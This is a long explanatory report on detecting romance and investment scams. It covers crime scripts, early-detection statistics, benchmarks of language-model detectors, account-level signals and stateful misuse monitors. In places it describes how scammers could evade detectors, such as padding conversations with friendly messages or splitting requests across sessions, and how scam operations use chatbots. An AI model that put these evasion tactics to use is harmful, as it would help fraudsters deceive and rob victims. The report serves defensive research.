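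The scammer may also never ask for money. Gressel and colleagues describe a persona that gradually reveals its financial expertise and offers it as mentoring. Oak and Shafiq describe investing as coming up casually, as an invitation. After hearing about good trades for weeks, the target may well be the one who asks how to start. It is unclear how often this happens, but when it does, the scammer's messages never contain the kind of request that gave Mark away in the furniture-maker example.

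Different evidence appears when the victim tries to withdraw a large sum and the scammers invent fees or freeze the account. Acharya and Holz found 275 narratives describing such fees, with new ones added each time, and 190 describing fake customer support. One victim had to make a deposit to "verify" an account before withdrawing anything. A genuine broker would normally deduct its charges from the balance.

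Romance fraud and investment fraud have always overlapped. Some of the women Whitty interviewed had agreed to look after a soldier's luggage. They first paid about £1,000 to renew its "diplomatic seals". Customs officers then supposedly found gold and cash inside, and the women had to pay around £20,000 to avoid losing it. They expected a share, and some came to care more about the money than the relationship. These cases from before 2013 already combined romance, imaginary wealth and invented fees. Romance-baiting added a website where victims can watch their imaginary wealth grow.

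### Crime scripts and grooming models

Criminologists use a related method called crime script analysis. A crime script sets out what an offender has to do before, during and after a crime, with the alternatives at each step, so that others can look for a step to block. In *Love as Bait*, Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan (2025) reviewed earlier research and built a nine-scene script for romance scams: setup, hunt, hook, shift, grooming, sting, payout, squeeze and aftermath. Each scene has several variations, and the scammer need not follow the scenes in order.

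Some of these scenes are easy to overlook in a three-phase model. The setup happens before any target receives a message. Gressel and colleagues' insiders described buying identities for $70 to $100 each to register dating and social media profiles, and copies of trading sites for a little over $200. The script also has separate scenes for the shift (the move to a private channel) and the payout. At each of these two points, a different company becomes able to see the fraud.

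*A crime script perspective on mapping the entry, continuation, and exit pathways* (Lazarus, Abubakari and Oseh-Ovarah, 2026) builds a crime script from court files and interviews with active and former offenders. The script covers the offender's career as well as the offence, from preparation to stopping fraud altogether. Offenders commonly stopped because of police pressure, falling income or moral conflict.

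Whitty took the word "grooming" from research on child sexual abuse, where it means befriending a child and winning the child's trust to make abuse possible. Offenders plan ahead and prepare the child's surroundings as well as the child. The comparison describes the method of romance fraud well but is less useful for detecting it. An adult stranger who seeks a child's trust online is a cause for concern from the first conversation, but adults on a dating app are expected to seek each other's trust.

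### Signs at each stage

The table lists signs that these studies report, with an innocent explanation for each. It separates the test from the sting because a small early request differs from a crisis.

| Stage | Observable sign | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | A stranger texts a "wrong number" and keeps chatting | People do mistype numbers, and some are friendly |
| Contact | Early questions about work, property and investments | Daters want to know whether their lives would fit together |
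| Grooming | Declares love within two weeks | Some people fall in love quickly, or say so too soon |
| Grooming | Writes every morning and evening | So do many couples |
| Grooming | Repeatedly postpones a meeting | Military service, illness, cost or shyness |
| Grooming | Asks to keep the relationship secret | A recent divorce, or a disapproving family |
| Grooming (investment) | Often mentions successful trades | People who trade like to talk about it |
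| Test | Asks for a phone, perfume or a small sum | A birthday, or a temporary shortage of cash |
| Sting | Needs money urgently for an emergency | Emergencies happen |
| Sting (investment) | Recommends a trading site and helps with the first deposit | A friend sharing a broker they really use |
| Continuation | Brings a new crisis soon after the last payment | One misfortune can cause another |
| Continuation (investment) | Says the target must deposit more before withdrawing | Some accounts do have identity checks or lock-in periods |
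| Re-victimisation | A stranger offers to recover lost money for an advance fee | Genuine lawyers sometimes ask for payment in advance |

Innocent explanations become less plausible for the signs towards the bottom. Many honest people write twice a day, but few need a third emergency loan from someone they have never met. A recent example of the final sign appears in the February OpenAI report, which describes a network that used ChatGPT to pose as law firms and offered to recover fraud victims' money.

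### Coding the six messages

The same stages can be applied to the messages that Mark sent Helen over six weeks.

| Message | Whitty (2013) | Gressel and colleagues | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Would like to write for a while before meeting | Grooming | Hook | Initial contact |
| 2. Asks how Helen slept and remembers her sister | Grooming | Line | Engagement |
| 3. Suggests moving to WhatsApp | Grooming | Hook | Engagement |
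| 4. Has nearly all his money in the workshop | Grooming | Line | Engagement |
| 5. Has looked at flights for June | Grooming | Line | Engagement |
| 6. Needs to borrow £4,000 for the supplier | Sting | Sinker | Termination |

The ideal profile stage came earlier, when Helen found Mark on the app. Message 6 follows Whitty's direct route to a crisis, with no small request first. If Helen pays, Mark can use the June flight from message 5 to create a near win by cancelling at the last moment and asking for help with whatever prevented the trip.

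Message 3 is hard to assign to a stage. Gressel and colleagues place the move to an encrypted app in the hook, so the conversation appears to go back from line to hook on day 16. Whitty places the same step in grooming. In the romance-baiting version, the talk of trading in message 4 would still belong to the line. Oak and Shafiq would call the offer in message 6 bait, and at that point nobody has asked Helen for money.

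All these codes apply only if Mark is a scammer. A stage label describes a message's role in a fraud, so developers of software that assigns such labels have to either assume there is a fraud or test for one separately.

### Objections

Much of the evidence comes from people who lost money and then told someone. The systematic review *What do we know about online romance fraud studies?* found that most studies focused on victims and only eight on offenders, and that every victim study outside Malaysia used data from the Global North. Victim data include few campaigns that fail in the first week. *A Sinister Fattening*, an analysis of 143 cryptocurrency scam incidents, raises the possibility that shame leads some victims to leave out the romantic part. Hindsight could also make an aimless conversation seem calculated.

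Evidence from offenders addresses part of this objection. Asyalı, Frank and Hölzmer (2026), in *Fake it till you make it*, analysed 26 manuals for running romance-baiting scams, obtained from Telegram channels. The manuals fit a sequence of hunting, raising and killing, which corresponds closely to hook, line and sinker. Earlier research had already established these three phases, so the finding is not completely independent, and workers may not do what the manuals prescribe. Still, the broad sequence is probably real, since the insiders interviewed by Gressel and colleagues also describe it and had no reason to reconstruct it from a victim's memories.

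Scams do not always go through every stage in order. In Whitty's cases, scammers skipped the small request, went back to grooming or never reached the later stages, and OpenAI has seen scammers make contact and apply emotional pressure at the same time. A detector that required every stage in the right order would miss these cases.

A harder problem is that the early stages resemble ordinary courtship. People who meet online also find an attractive profile, exchange confidences, declare their love and plan a future together, so a conversation can pass through the first half of any of these models without a scammer in it. None of the studies measured how often sincere couples display the same signs. Whitty notes one difference, that most online daters try to meet within weeks to check whether the person matches the profile. The 2015 paper therefore advises daters to insist on meeting within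 a month. This is sensible advice, but it would make a poor rule for detection software because it would also flag sincere couples who live far apart. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that scammers routinely use face-swapping software in brief "verification" calls, so a video call is a weaker check than it used to be.

Scammers also change their scripts. The SOCA officer had noticed new stories replacing old ones in the years before Whitty's study. Romance-baiting scammers now pose as friends, mentors and business contacts as well as lovers, according to Asyalı and colleagues. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes one Cambodian network that ran investment, romance, gambling and police-impersonation schemes at the same time and often blended them. A detector trained on stories about widowed generals may not recognise other personas, such as the successful woman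 in the beauty industry whom one trafficking survivor had to play.

The best reply to these objections is that a detector doesn't need a fixed order. It needs only some stages whose signs are more common in fraud than in sincere relationships, and it can combine those signs in whatever order they appear. Suppose that six weeks of excuses for not meeting have a likelihood ratio of 5, and an early remark that one's money is tied up has a ratio of 3. These figures are invented, like the ratios of 1.6 for the move to WhatsApp and 80 for the request in message 6. If the signs are independent of one another, their ratios multiply. With one conversation in 1,000 fraudulent, the first three signs give odds of

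(5 × 3 × 1.6) : 999 = 24 : 999,

or a probability of about 2.3%. The request for £4,000 then raises the odds to 1,920 : 999, or about 66%. The same request with no history behind it would give only about 7%. The order of the factors makes no difference, and a missing stage just means one factor fewer.

This approach works well when stages overlap or are missing, but it only partly handles new scripts. A scammer can change the story but still has to get money from the target, so signs tied to payment should stay useful longer than signs tied to a profession or a phrase. The approach helps little during courtship, because a detector that uses only informative signs will find few of them in the early weeks. In the example, the probability stays below 3% until Mark asks for money.

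The multiplication can also mislead. A sincere soldier on a remote base can't visit, can't make video calls and may have trouble reaching a bank account, all for the same reason. A detector that treats these as three independent pieces of evidence will greatly overestimate the probability that the soldier is a fraud. To avoid this, it would need data on how often the signs occur together in sincere relationships as well as in scams.

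The informative signs can prevent losses even when they come late, because many victims pay repeatedly. Some people in Whitty's study sent small sums for years.

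## Detecting fraud from a whole conversation

Conversation-level monitoring means judging each message together with everything the two people have said before it. After every new message, the detector updates a risk score for the conversation and decides whether to act, for example by warning the user. It therefore needs one rule for combining evidence and another for deciding when the evidence is strong enough to act on.

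### Finished and unfinished conversations

Much research deals with the easier problem of sorting finished conversations into scams and legitimate ones. Given all six weeks of Mark's messages to Helen, a detector can use the request for £4,000 on day 41 to reinterpret everything before it. To protect Helen, it has to judge the conversation on day 10 or day 25, using only what Mark has written by then. Two detectors may classify every finished conversation correctly and still differ greatly in value if one flags the fraud before Helen pays and the other flags it afterwards.

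*Early Detection of Sexual Predators in Chats* (Vogt, Leser and Akbik, 2021) gives a precise definition of early detection that also suits fraud. The system examines the first message, then the first two, and so on. At each step it either raises a warning, which ends the process, or waits for the next message. It never declares a conversation safe while more messages may arrive, because scammers could evade a system that stopped checking after a harmless month by waiting that long.

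Waiting usually makes a decision more accurate, but leaves the target less time to act on it. Ma, Yanai and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios*, measured this trade-off in calls between a bank and a customer whose payment looks suspicious. Their software follows the customer's explanation and picks the likely scam from a list of 18. At the first turn that contained any evidence, it was right 56–58% of the time. One more turn raised its accuracy by 11 to 16 percentage points, and after six more turns it reached 78–79%. A bank can ask the customer another question, but in a courtship the next informative message may be weeks away, and it may be the request for money.

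Designers also have to choose what a detector keeps from a long conversation. Vogt and colleagues' system processes only the last 50 messages at a time, so it would lose a hometown that Mark mentioned in week one. The detector that Adnan and colleagues built keeps a running summary instead, including who the sender claims to be and who they appear to be. It writes the first summary after three messages, then updates it every five messages while it detects no threat and every two once the threat appears high. This takes much less computation than reprocessing hundreds of messages each time, but if the summary leaves out the hometown, a later check can't detect that Mark has given a different one.

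### Sequential testing

The statistician Abraham Wald developed the standard method for such decisions in the 1940s, so that inspectors could stop sampling a batch of goods as soon as the results were clear. Applied to a conversation, his sequential probability ratio test works as follows:

1. Start a running ratio at 1.
2. After each message, multiply it by the message's likelihood ratio.
3. If the running ratio reaches an upper limit A, decide that the conversation is fraudulent.
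4. If it falls to a lower limit B, decide that the conversation is innocent.
5. Otherwise, wait for the next message.

The limits depend on the errors that the user of the test will accept. If α is the false positive rate and β is the share of frauds missed, then approximately

A = (1 − β) ÷ α and B = β ÷ (1 − α).

For a false positive rate of 0.1% and a miss rate of 10%, A is 900 and B is about 0.1. A fraud detector should leave out step 4, for the reason Vogt and colleagues give. Without that step, the upper limit still limits false alarms. If the likelihood ratios are correct, on average at most one innocent conversation in 900 will ever reach a limit of 900, however long the conversations last.

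The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is fraudulent, so the odds of fraud start at 1 to 9,999. The table tracks a romance-baiting conversation.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Running ratio | Probability of fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 1 | 0.01% |
| 300 friendly messages | 1.01 each | 20 | 0.2% |
| A move to a private app | 3 | 59 | 0.6% |
| Refused video calls | 5 | 297 | 2.9% |
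| Talk of trading gains | 20 | 5,937 | 37% |
| A request for a deposit | 50 | about 296,800 | 97% |

With a limit of 900, the detector warns the target when the conversation turns to trading gains, before the deposit request. At that point, fraud is still less likely than not. A service that warns only when the probability of fraud exceeds 50% needs a limit of 9,999, which in this example delays the warning until the deposit request.

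A patient scammer could exploit the running ratio by sending many friendly messages first. If these messages are slightly more typical of sincere couples than of scammers, with a ratio of 0.99 each, three hundred of them reduce the running ratio to about 0.05. The four later signs then raise it to only about 735, below the limit of 900, so the detector never gives a warning.

The cumulative sum method, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, prevents this by never letting the running ratio fall below 1:

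new running ratio = the larger of 1 and (old running ratio × ratio of the new message).

(Statisticians usually add logarithms instead of multiplying ratios, which explains the name.) Harmless messages can no longer push the ratio below 1 and offset later signs of fraud, so the same four signs now take it to 15,000. But this removes the long-run protection against false alarms. Each return to 1 gives an innocent couple another chance to trigger an alarm, and if they write to each other for long enough, they eventually will.

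The table also gives friendly messages too much weight because it treats them as independent. Once two people start wishing each other good morning every day, another such message is about as likely in a romance as in a fraud. A correct calculation would compare how probable each message is in a fraud and in a romance, given all the messages before it, and by the hundredth endearment the ratio would be very close to 1. If the 300 messages contain only as much information as 30 independent ones, they multiply the odds of fraud by 1.35 instead of 20. The probability of fraud is then about 4% instead of 37% after the talk of trading gains, and 67% instead of 97% after the deposit request.

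Ignoring this dependence can also lead to false accusations. If each friendly message had a likelihood ratio of 1.01, a thousand of them with no other evidence would put the probability of fraud at 68%, so the detector would flag genuine couples who write to each other often.

The deposit request may also never reach the detector. When a chatbot builds the trust and a person takes over to extract the money, as Gressel and colleagues expect, the chatbot company's estimate would stop at 37%, or at 4% after correcting for dependence. If a scam worker uses the chatbot only to translate some of the messages, the company may not learn about the refused video calls either. A messaging app would also miss the deposit request if the scammer made it by phone.

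### Lessons from grooming detection

Researchers tried early detection on child grooming before they tried it on fraud. Vogt and colleagues used 497 complete chats between convicted offenders and adult volunteers who had posed as children. For comparison, they used about 29,000 segments of innocent conversation from public chat services, including some sexual conversations between consenting adults. They trained several versions of BERT, a small language model that can be adapted to sort text, to classify a moving window of the 50 most recent messages as grooming or not. The system raised a warning when more than five of the last ten windows were classified as grooming. A higher threshold raised precision but lowered recall and delayed warnings.

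To score speed, Vogt and colleagues gave each correct warning a penalty that depends on l, the number of messages exchanged before it:

penalty(l) = −1 + 2 ÷ (1 + e^(−p(l − 1))).

A warning right after the first message has no penalty, and the penalty approaches 1 as warnings come later. The parameter p controls how quickly the penalty rises. It was set so that the penalty is 0.5 at 90 messages, because a typical chat contained about 20 grooming messages by then. Speed is 1 minus the median penalty. Multiplying speed by F1, a standard average of precision and recall, gives the latency-weighted F1. The best version had a precision of 82%, a recall of 96% and a speed of 0.91, for a latency-weighted F1 of 0.81. Half of its correct warnings came within 18 messages.

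A combined score makes systems easy to rank, but it depends on a judgement about how much delay is as bad as one mistake. Counting messages also suits fraud poorly, because a warning needs to come before the target pays, which may happen within 50 messages or after more than 2,000.

Precision was much lower in a later test. In *Revisiting Early Detection of Sexual Predators via Turn-level Optimization*, An, Ryu and colleagues (2025) retested the method on 69 complete grooming chats and 11,733 innocent segments. The strongest version of the older system caught all 69 chats, but its precision was only 21.5%. The two studies' results imply similar false positive rates of roughly 2–3%. The main difference is that grooming made up 11% of the cases in the original test and 0.6% in the retest.

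An and colleagues also checked whether each warning came at a message that experts had labelled as risky. By this stricter standard, precision fell to 4.7%. The older system often flagged the right chat but at the wrong message. Nearly half of its warnings came at messages unrelated to grooming, and another 29% came while the two people were exchanging ordinary personal information.

They then trained a new model on labels for individual messages and rewarded it for warnings that were early and correct. Its precision by the stricter standard was 47.5%, and its recall was 98%. It achieved this partly by waiting longer to warn, which reduced its speed from 0.69 to 0.57.

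These results can't be applied directly to fraud. In the retest, the average grooming chat had 2,050 messages and the average innocent segment had 36. A long chat gives a detector many more chances to raise an alarm, so high recall was easy to achieve, and the false positive rate is weak evidence of how often the detector would flag innocent conversations that last for months. Vogt and colleagues acknowledge that their data contain no complete innocent chats and few close relationships. Sincere online couples have close relationships and complete innocent chats, and a fraud detector must not flag them. Grooming also tends to turn sexual, which gives a detector something to find, while a romance scam may contain nothing as distinctive until someone mentions money.

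### Predicting when a scam will reach its final phase

The nearest equivalent for fraud is *PreScam*, which Sun and colleagues released in May 2026. They began with 177,989 reports to the Better Business Bureau and used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to pick out 25,402 that described a back-and-forth exchange. They then removed those that had too few rounds or that the software had garbled, which left 11,573 conversations in 20 categories. Job scams make up 31.6% of these and phishing 12.3%. Every other category, including romance, is smaller.

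*PreScam* gives models two tasks. In the first, the model reads the conversation up to a given turn and estimates the probability that the scammer's next move will begin the final phase, in which the scammer tries to collect. The researchers trained several models on 80% of the conversations and tested them on the rest. They also gave the task to general-purpose language models with instructions but no examples.

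The table shows three measures. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a turn just before the final phase than to an earlier one, so guessing scores 50%. AUPR averages a model's precision over all possible thresholds. Alert time is how many turns before the final phase a model first raises an alarm, when its threshold is set to give a 10% false positive rate.

| Model | AUC | AUPR | Alert time (turns) |
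|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained | 83.4% | 65.6% | 1.50 |
| Word frequencies, trained | 81.1% | 61.6% | 1.58 |
| Turn number only, trained | 77.6% | 53.3% | 1.76 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, prompted | 69.9% | 47.3% | 1.74 |
| Qwen3-235B, prompted | 68.7% | 45.2% | 1.33 |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 67.4% | 44.9% | 1.80 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, prompted | 63.3% | 41.9% | 2.03 |

The trained models were clearly better than the prompted ones at detecting that the final phase was near. On AUC and AUPR, all four prompted models did worse than a formula whose only input was the number of turns so far.

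That formula does well because the conversations in *PreScam* are short, averaging 3.87 rounds between first contact and the final phase. A trained model can learn this pace from the data, but the prompts didn't mention it to the other models. Part of the gap therefore probably reflects familiarity with the dataset rather than a better understanding of scams. All four prompted models are also much weaker than the best models available in late 2026.

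Every conversation in *PreScam* comes from a report of a scam, so the false positives behind the 10% rate are early turns of scams, not innocent conversations. The dataset therefore can't show how often a model would wrongly flag sincere couples. If a model flags a real scam in the first round, *PreScam* may count the flag as an error, even though the target would want the warning. A long alert time also doesn't necessarily mean that a model is good. Grok gave the earliest alarms but was the worst at telling late turns from early ones, and the formula based on turn number gave earlier alarms than BERT.

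In the second task, the model has to predict everything the scammer will do next. GPT-4o-mini judged how many of the scammer's real actions each prediction covered, and in a check of 199 actions it agreed with a human reviewer on 92%. With no limit on the number of predictions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 covered 79% of the actions. When it had to predict exactly as many actions as remained, its coverage fell to 64%. DeepSeek-V3.2 covered 76% with no limit, but nearly half of the actions it predicted did not match any in the report. The models seem better at predicting what scammers tend to do than what a particular scammer will do next. A forecast might still make a warning more convincing, because the target could watch for the predicted request, but Sun and colleagues did not test this.

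Trained models also did better in Ma and colleagues' study of bank calls. Their software named the right broad type of scam in 84% of turns, compared with 72% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which received five worked examples. This is only partly independent support, since the two teams share several members and both relied on Better Business Bureau reports. The paper's abstract describes the 1,115 test calls as real, but a security company generated them based on real calls, for privacy reasons. The training calls came from the same source, so the trained models could also have learned patterns specific to that source.

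Topcuoglu and colleagues, on the other hand, found that prompted language models did better than fine-tuned ones on kinds of scam missing from the training data. The findings are compatible, because fine-tuning helps with scams that resemble past ones, while broad knowledge helps when scammers change the story, which they do regularly. A company that relied only on a fine-tuned model would have to keep collecting new scams to train it on.

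### Software that names the stage

Some software tries to tell users which stage of a scam they are in. In October 2026, Liu and colleagues described a chatbot for Line, a messaging app widely used in Taiwan. The user sends it a message or an account of what has happened. OpenAI's GPT-4o assigns the text to one of Whitty's seven stages and lists the features that led to the choice, such as a claim of urgency. The user can then ask for an explanation or advice.

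On the 152 test texts from Reddit, the chatbot chose the right stage for 100. Its results for each stage rest on small samples:

| Stage | Correct | Texts |
|---|---|---|
| Motivated target | 9 | 12 |
| Ideal profile | 9 | 13 |
| Grooming | 43 | 58 |
| Sting | 8 | 28 |
| Continuation | 13 | 14 |
| Sexual abuse | 4 | 4 |
| Re-victimisation | 14 | 23 |

The perfect score for sexual abuse comes from four texts, so the true accuracy could be as low as 40%. The low score for the sting matters more, because a warning at that stage could still prevent the first payment. However, even from the wrong answers at that stage, a user would have learned that the request looked like part of a scam.

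Liu and colleagues expect the chatbot to do better in real use, when it has the user's earlier messages. This is plausible because a first request for money differs from a third mainly in what came before it. But they tested every text without context, so they have not measured whether it does better.

The test also included no innocent conversations. Under the published instructions, GPT-4o must choose the best-fitting stage for each message from seven options, none of which is "not a scam". The chatbot can report that it found no risk, but the test doesn't show how often it would do so for someone in a sincere relationship. Until someone measures this, the stage labels are better suited to explaining a suspected scam than to finding one.

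### How the two sides respond to each other

A conversation also contains evidence that appears only when both people's messages are read together. In *Making Sense of Scams*, Mao, Keung and colleagues (2026) measured how closely each reply matched the message it answered in words, grammar, meaning and broader topic. They used the 83 real romance scam conversations, averaging 638 messages each, on which Adnan and colleagues tested their detector. In 47 of these, they could examine the 40 exchanges leading up to the scammer's first money-related request.

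Similarity in words and grammar stayed level throughout. Similarity in meaning and topic was stable for about 30 exchanges, then fell steadily over the last ten. In one example, a supposed officer writes a long account of letters, approvals and leave forms from the United Nations, and the other person replies, "Then everything sounds very positive." The scammer has started preparing a story to justify a payment, and the target is responding politely.

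If this pattern is reliable, it could give a warning shortly before the request. But the team did not measure the same scores in long innocent relationships, where they might also fall whenever one partner explains something like a mortgage. Also, the person replying to these scammers was a researcher, who may have shown less interest in the details than someone in love would.

Mao and colleagues also tested whether the scores help people spot scams. Thirty participants read ten scam dialogues and ten innocent ones matched for topic, length and style. Without help, their precision was 56% and their recall 67%, a poor result when half of the dialogues are scams. Alerts for suspicious keywords raised precision only to 59% and left recall unchanged. With all four similarity scores and a hint about the pattern, precision rose to 81% and recall to 83%. The ten scams came from the collection in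 which the team had found the pattern, so performance on new scams could be lower. Still, this is one of the few tests in which the innocent conversations closely resembled the scams.

### Simulated scams

Because real conversations are hard to obtain, many researchers generate them with language models. In *Personalized Attacks of Social Engineering in Multi-turn Conversations*, Kumarage, Johnson and colleagues (2025) had one model play an attacker and another play a target with a specified personality. The attacker posed as a recruiter, a journalist or a funding agency, and tried to obtain personal data, financial details or intellectual property (patents and trademarks). The team generated 900 attacks of about ten turns each, plus 450 innocent conversations in which the attacker model kept the same role but had no malicious goal.

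Failed attacks were fairly easy to detect because the attacker openly asked for information. Detectors had more trouble when the attacker had gained the target's trust but had not yet obtained much. This fits the argument that slow scams are hard to recognise before the scammer makes a request, although none of the simulated conversations involved a romance.

The team's own detector uses several small models to examine the target's personality, the attacker's tactics and any sensitive information, and a larger model to make the decision. Its accuracy was 81%, compared with 58% for GPT-4o given no examples. If half of the test conversations were attacks, as the published scores suggest, GPT-4o caught only about 16% of the attacks but flagged no innocent conversations. The new detector caught about 82% of the attacks but also flagged about 20% of the innocent conversations. It also received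 the target's personality profile and a list of possible tactics in advance, which a real service would not normally have.

A detector trained on simulated conversations can learn quirks of the simulation instead of signs of fraud. *A Synthetic Conversational Smishing Dataset for Social Engineering Detection* (2026) contains 3,201 generated text-message scams aimed at older people. Simple models based on word frequencies did better on it than larger language models trained for the task. The researchers attribute this to the small amount of training data and to limits on how much text the larger models could read. Another possible reason is that the model used to generate the scams repeated certain phrases.

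Its successor, *An Expanded Synthetic Conversation Dataset for Multi-Turn Smishing Detection* (2026), documents faults of this kind. Hundreds of conversations about government impersonation, health insurance and fake kidnappings began with the opening of a different scam, in which the caller pretends to be a grandchild. In the kidnapping scripts, the model often made supposedly sceptical targets give in, and some conversations ended in repeated farewells. A detector could score well by recognising these faults, which real scams would not contain.

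Simulations can still test a detector's memory, for example by placing a contradiction 200 messages after the original claim. They also let researchers compare detectors on identical conversations without exposing anyone's private life. But they can't establish how often sincere couples show a particular sign, because its frequency in a simulation depends on what the researchers asked the model to write.

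### Conversations that victims remember

Victims' reports describe real events, but they are summaries. *PreScam* starts from reports that average only 275 words and reduces each scam to a handful of rounds. The woman who lost £60,000 to the fake boxing promoter exchanged more than 14,000 messages with him. A report about such a fraud would probably mention the promise to visit, the goods at the port and the payments. It would leave out nearly all of the ordinary talk, which makes up most of what a detector would have to read.

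Reports are therefore good evidence of which events mattered and roughly what order they came in, but poor evidence of timing. An alert 1.5 turns before the final phase of a remembered scam could have come an hour or a month before that phase in the real one. Hindsight can also make the early stages look more suspicious than they were, so a detector that performs well on reports could have far fewer signs of fraud to detect in the original messages.

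Real transcripts of both scams and innocent conversations would avoid these problems. *It Warned Me Just at the Right Moment* (2025), a study of phone scams, used Chinese transcripts of real scam calls and real ordinary calls, along with simulated ones. A phone scam may end within one call, so call transcripts are much easier to compare than relationships that last for months. None of the romance-scam studies described here had a comparable set of complete conversations between sincere partners who met online. Without one, researchers can estimate how many scams a detector catches, but not how many sincere couples it would wrongly flag.

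## Detecting fraud from accounts and groups of accounts

Companies that look beyond a single conversation can catch some lies that its text alone can't reveal. On day 16, for example, Mark told Helen that he hardly opened the dating app now that he had met her. Their conversation doesn't show whether this is true, but if the dating service finds that his account sent the same sentence to 39 other women that week, it can tell that the claim is false.

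Account-level monitoring means judging all of one account's activity, across its conversations and over time. Cross-account monitoring means looking for patterns that appear only when a company compares several accounts.

### Accounts, people and campaigns

An account is a registration with one company. It may be a person's login or a key that lets a program send requests. Companies can suspend accounts, but they want to stop campaigns. Accounts and campaigns rarely correspond one-to-one with each other or with individual people.

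Scam workers often manage dozens of conversations at once, according to Gressel and colleagues, and several workers may operate one persona. As an invented example, suppose an office employs 50 workers who each court 40 targets, for a total of 2,000 conversations. The workers share five chatbot accounts and 100 dating profiles registered with bought identities. On average, each dating profile has 20 of the conversations, and each chatbot account is used by ten workers writing to 400 targets. Neither the dating company nor the chatbot company sees an account that matches one worker, and each sees only part of the campaign.

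Detection is further complicated because a model provider's customer is often a business with its own users, whose requests all arrive through that business's account. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends that developers attach a "safety identifier" to each request, such as a username or email address hashed into a code that does not show the original. OpenAI can then link one end user's requests without receiving the person's name. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes passing the same kind of code to Anthropic and Meta.

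Identifiers let a provider act against one user instead of a whole business. In its cybersecurity rules, for example, OpenAI warns that it may suspend an entire organisation, rather than just the affected user, if the organisation sends no identifiers. However, identifiers are optional and the developer assigns them, so they are little help if the developer is working for scammers.

Identifiers can also point to the wrong person. When software plays the persona, the "end user" is the target. Each identifier is tied to one target's friendly conversation, and the campaign is visible only across the developer's whole account. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company blocks an identifier after a high-confidence violation and cannot currently unblock it. In this case, a block would cut off one target and leave the persona talking to all the others.

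### Signals above the conversation

The table lists signals that a company can find only by looking beyond one conversation.

| Signal | Where it appears | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| One persona writes to many targets | One account, or several with the same life story | A companion app, or a novelist drafting letters |
| Many strangers' messages pasted in for a reply | One account | A translator, or a customer-service desk |
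| Accounts start and stop work together | Several accounts | Any office with fixed hours |
| Shared payment or network details | Several accounts | A family, a company or a university |
| Staff fines, debts or dormitory lists beside love letters | One account, or several linked ones | Few, if the love letters come from invented people |

Pasted replies are probably the most useful of these signals to a chatbot company. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes scammers who entered messages that seemed to come from targets and asked the model to continue in a fake persona's voice. A nervous dater might paste in messages from one match and ask for help replying, but is unlikely to do so with forty matches, using the same life story each time.

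None of the scam studies measured how well working hours identify a scam office. Some evidence comes from another kind of abuse, in which companies secretly collect a model's answers to train a competing model. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) lists identical patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing among the signs that linked one group of accounts. It also gives an example of a prompt asking for careful data analysis, which would look normal from any one customer, but variations of such prompts arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts.

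Shared details can connect accounts even when the conversations have nothing in common. Ma and colleagues drew a graph in which each point is a reported scam and a line joins two reports that share an IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection), a web domain, an email address or a phone number. Every connected group is a potential campaign. If report A shares a phone number with B, and B shares a domain with C, all three belong to one group, even if A and C share no details.

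Linking accounts by shared details can reveal an organisation that changes one detail at a time, but a single bad link can also merge unrelated groups. VPNs make network links particularly unreliable, and most of the insiders whom Gressel and colleagues asked about AI reached ChatGPT through one. A shared VPN address could link a scam worker to honest customers, while two workers at neighbouring desks might appear to be in different countries.

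Evidence of scam administration is rarer and much more informative. OpenAI found one scam centre, probably in Myanmar, that used OpenAI's models to assign desks and dormitory places as well as to write scam content. Such evidence has a high likelihood ratio, but searching for it probably has low recall because an organisation can easily keep its staff records elsewhere.

Invented figures show why one signal is seldom enough. Suppose that one account in 10,000 belongs to a scam office. Of these accounts, 60% answer more than ten strangers in the voice of one persona, compared with 0.1% of other accounts. The likelihood ratio is 600, yet the probability that such an account is fraudulent is only about 6%. If the account also contains records of staff fines, and these have a ratio of 50, the probability rises to

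(600 × 50) ÷ (600 × 50 + 9,999) ≈ 75%.

As with signs inside a conversation, this multiplication is valid only if the two signals are independent. A customer-service company whose employees all sign their messages "Anna" might show both signals for the same innocent reason.

*Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse* (2026) proposes combining evidence about a group with evidence about its members. The system first scores a period of activity without seeing which accounts took part. It checks the participants only after fixing that score, and it adds up the scores for each account over many periods. Unusual activity alone does not prove coordination, and repeated appearances alone do not make an account suspicious.

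A messaging service could apply this method to "wrong number" texts. It would find hours with far more of these texts than normal, then look for accounts that were repeatedly active in those hours. Scores can be negative as well as positive, so a busy innocent account that is also active in normal hours would not keep looking more suspicious. The method depends on a good estimate of normal activity, and the paper recommends giving no score where that estimate is poor.

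### Keeping evidence between sessions

Most of these signals require a stateful monitor, which keeps evidence from one session to the next. A stateless monitor starts again each session, so a scam worker who opens a new chat for each target would look like a new user every time. A provider may not have the record of past activity that stateful monitoring needs if it has agreed to zero data retention, which means it does not keep a customer's prompts and answers.

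Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, tested whether such a record helps to identify users who split dangerous questions about biology and cybersecurity into smaller requests that look harmless one at a time. They built artificial histories of 10 to 400 requests. Harmful users' histories contained parts of questions that well-protected models refuse to answer. Innocent users' histories contained parts of related questions that the same models do answer, so a detector could not succeed just by recognising the subject.

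The simplest stateful monitor keeps a rolling window of only the most recent requests. It worked well when about half of a harmful user's requests were harmful. When more of the requests were ordinary, the harmful ones dropped out of the window before enough of them had accumulated.

The researchers' alternative was a buffer that keeps up to 30 of the user's most suspicious requests, however old they are:

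1. A small model gives every request a score for harmfulness.
2. The buffer stores the highest-scoring requests from the user's whole history.
3. When a new request arrives, a second model reads the buffer, with the most suspicious request first.
4. The second model labels the user as harmful or benign.

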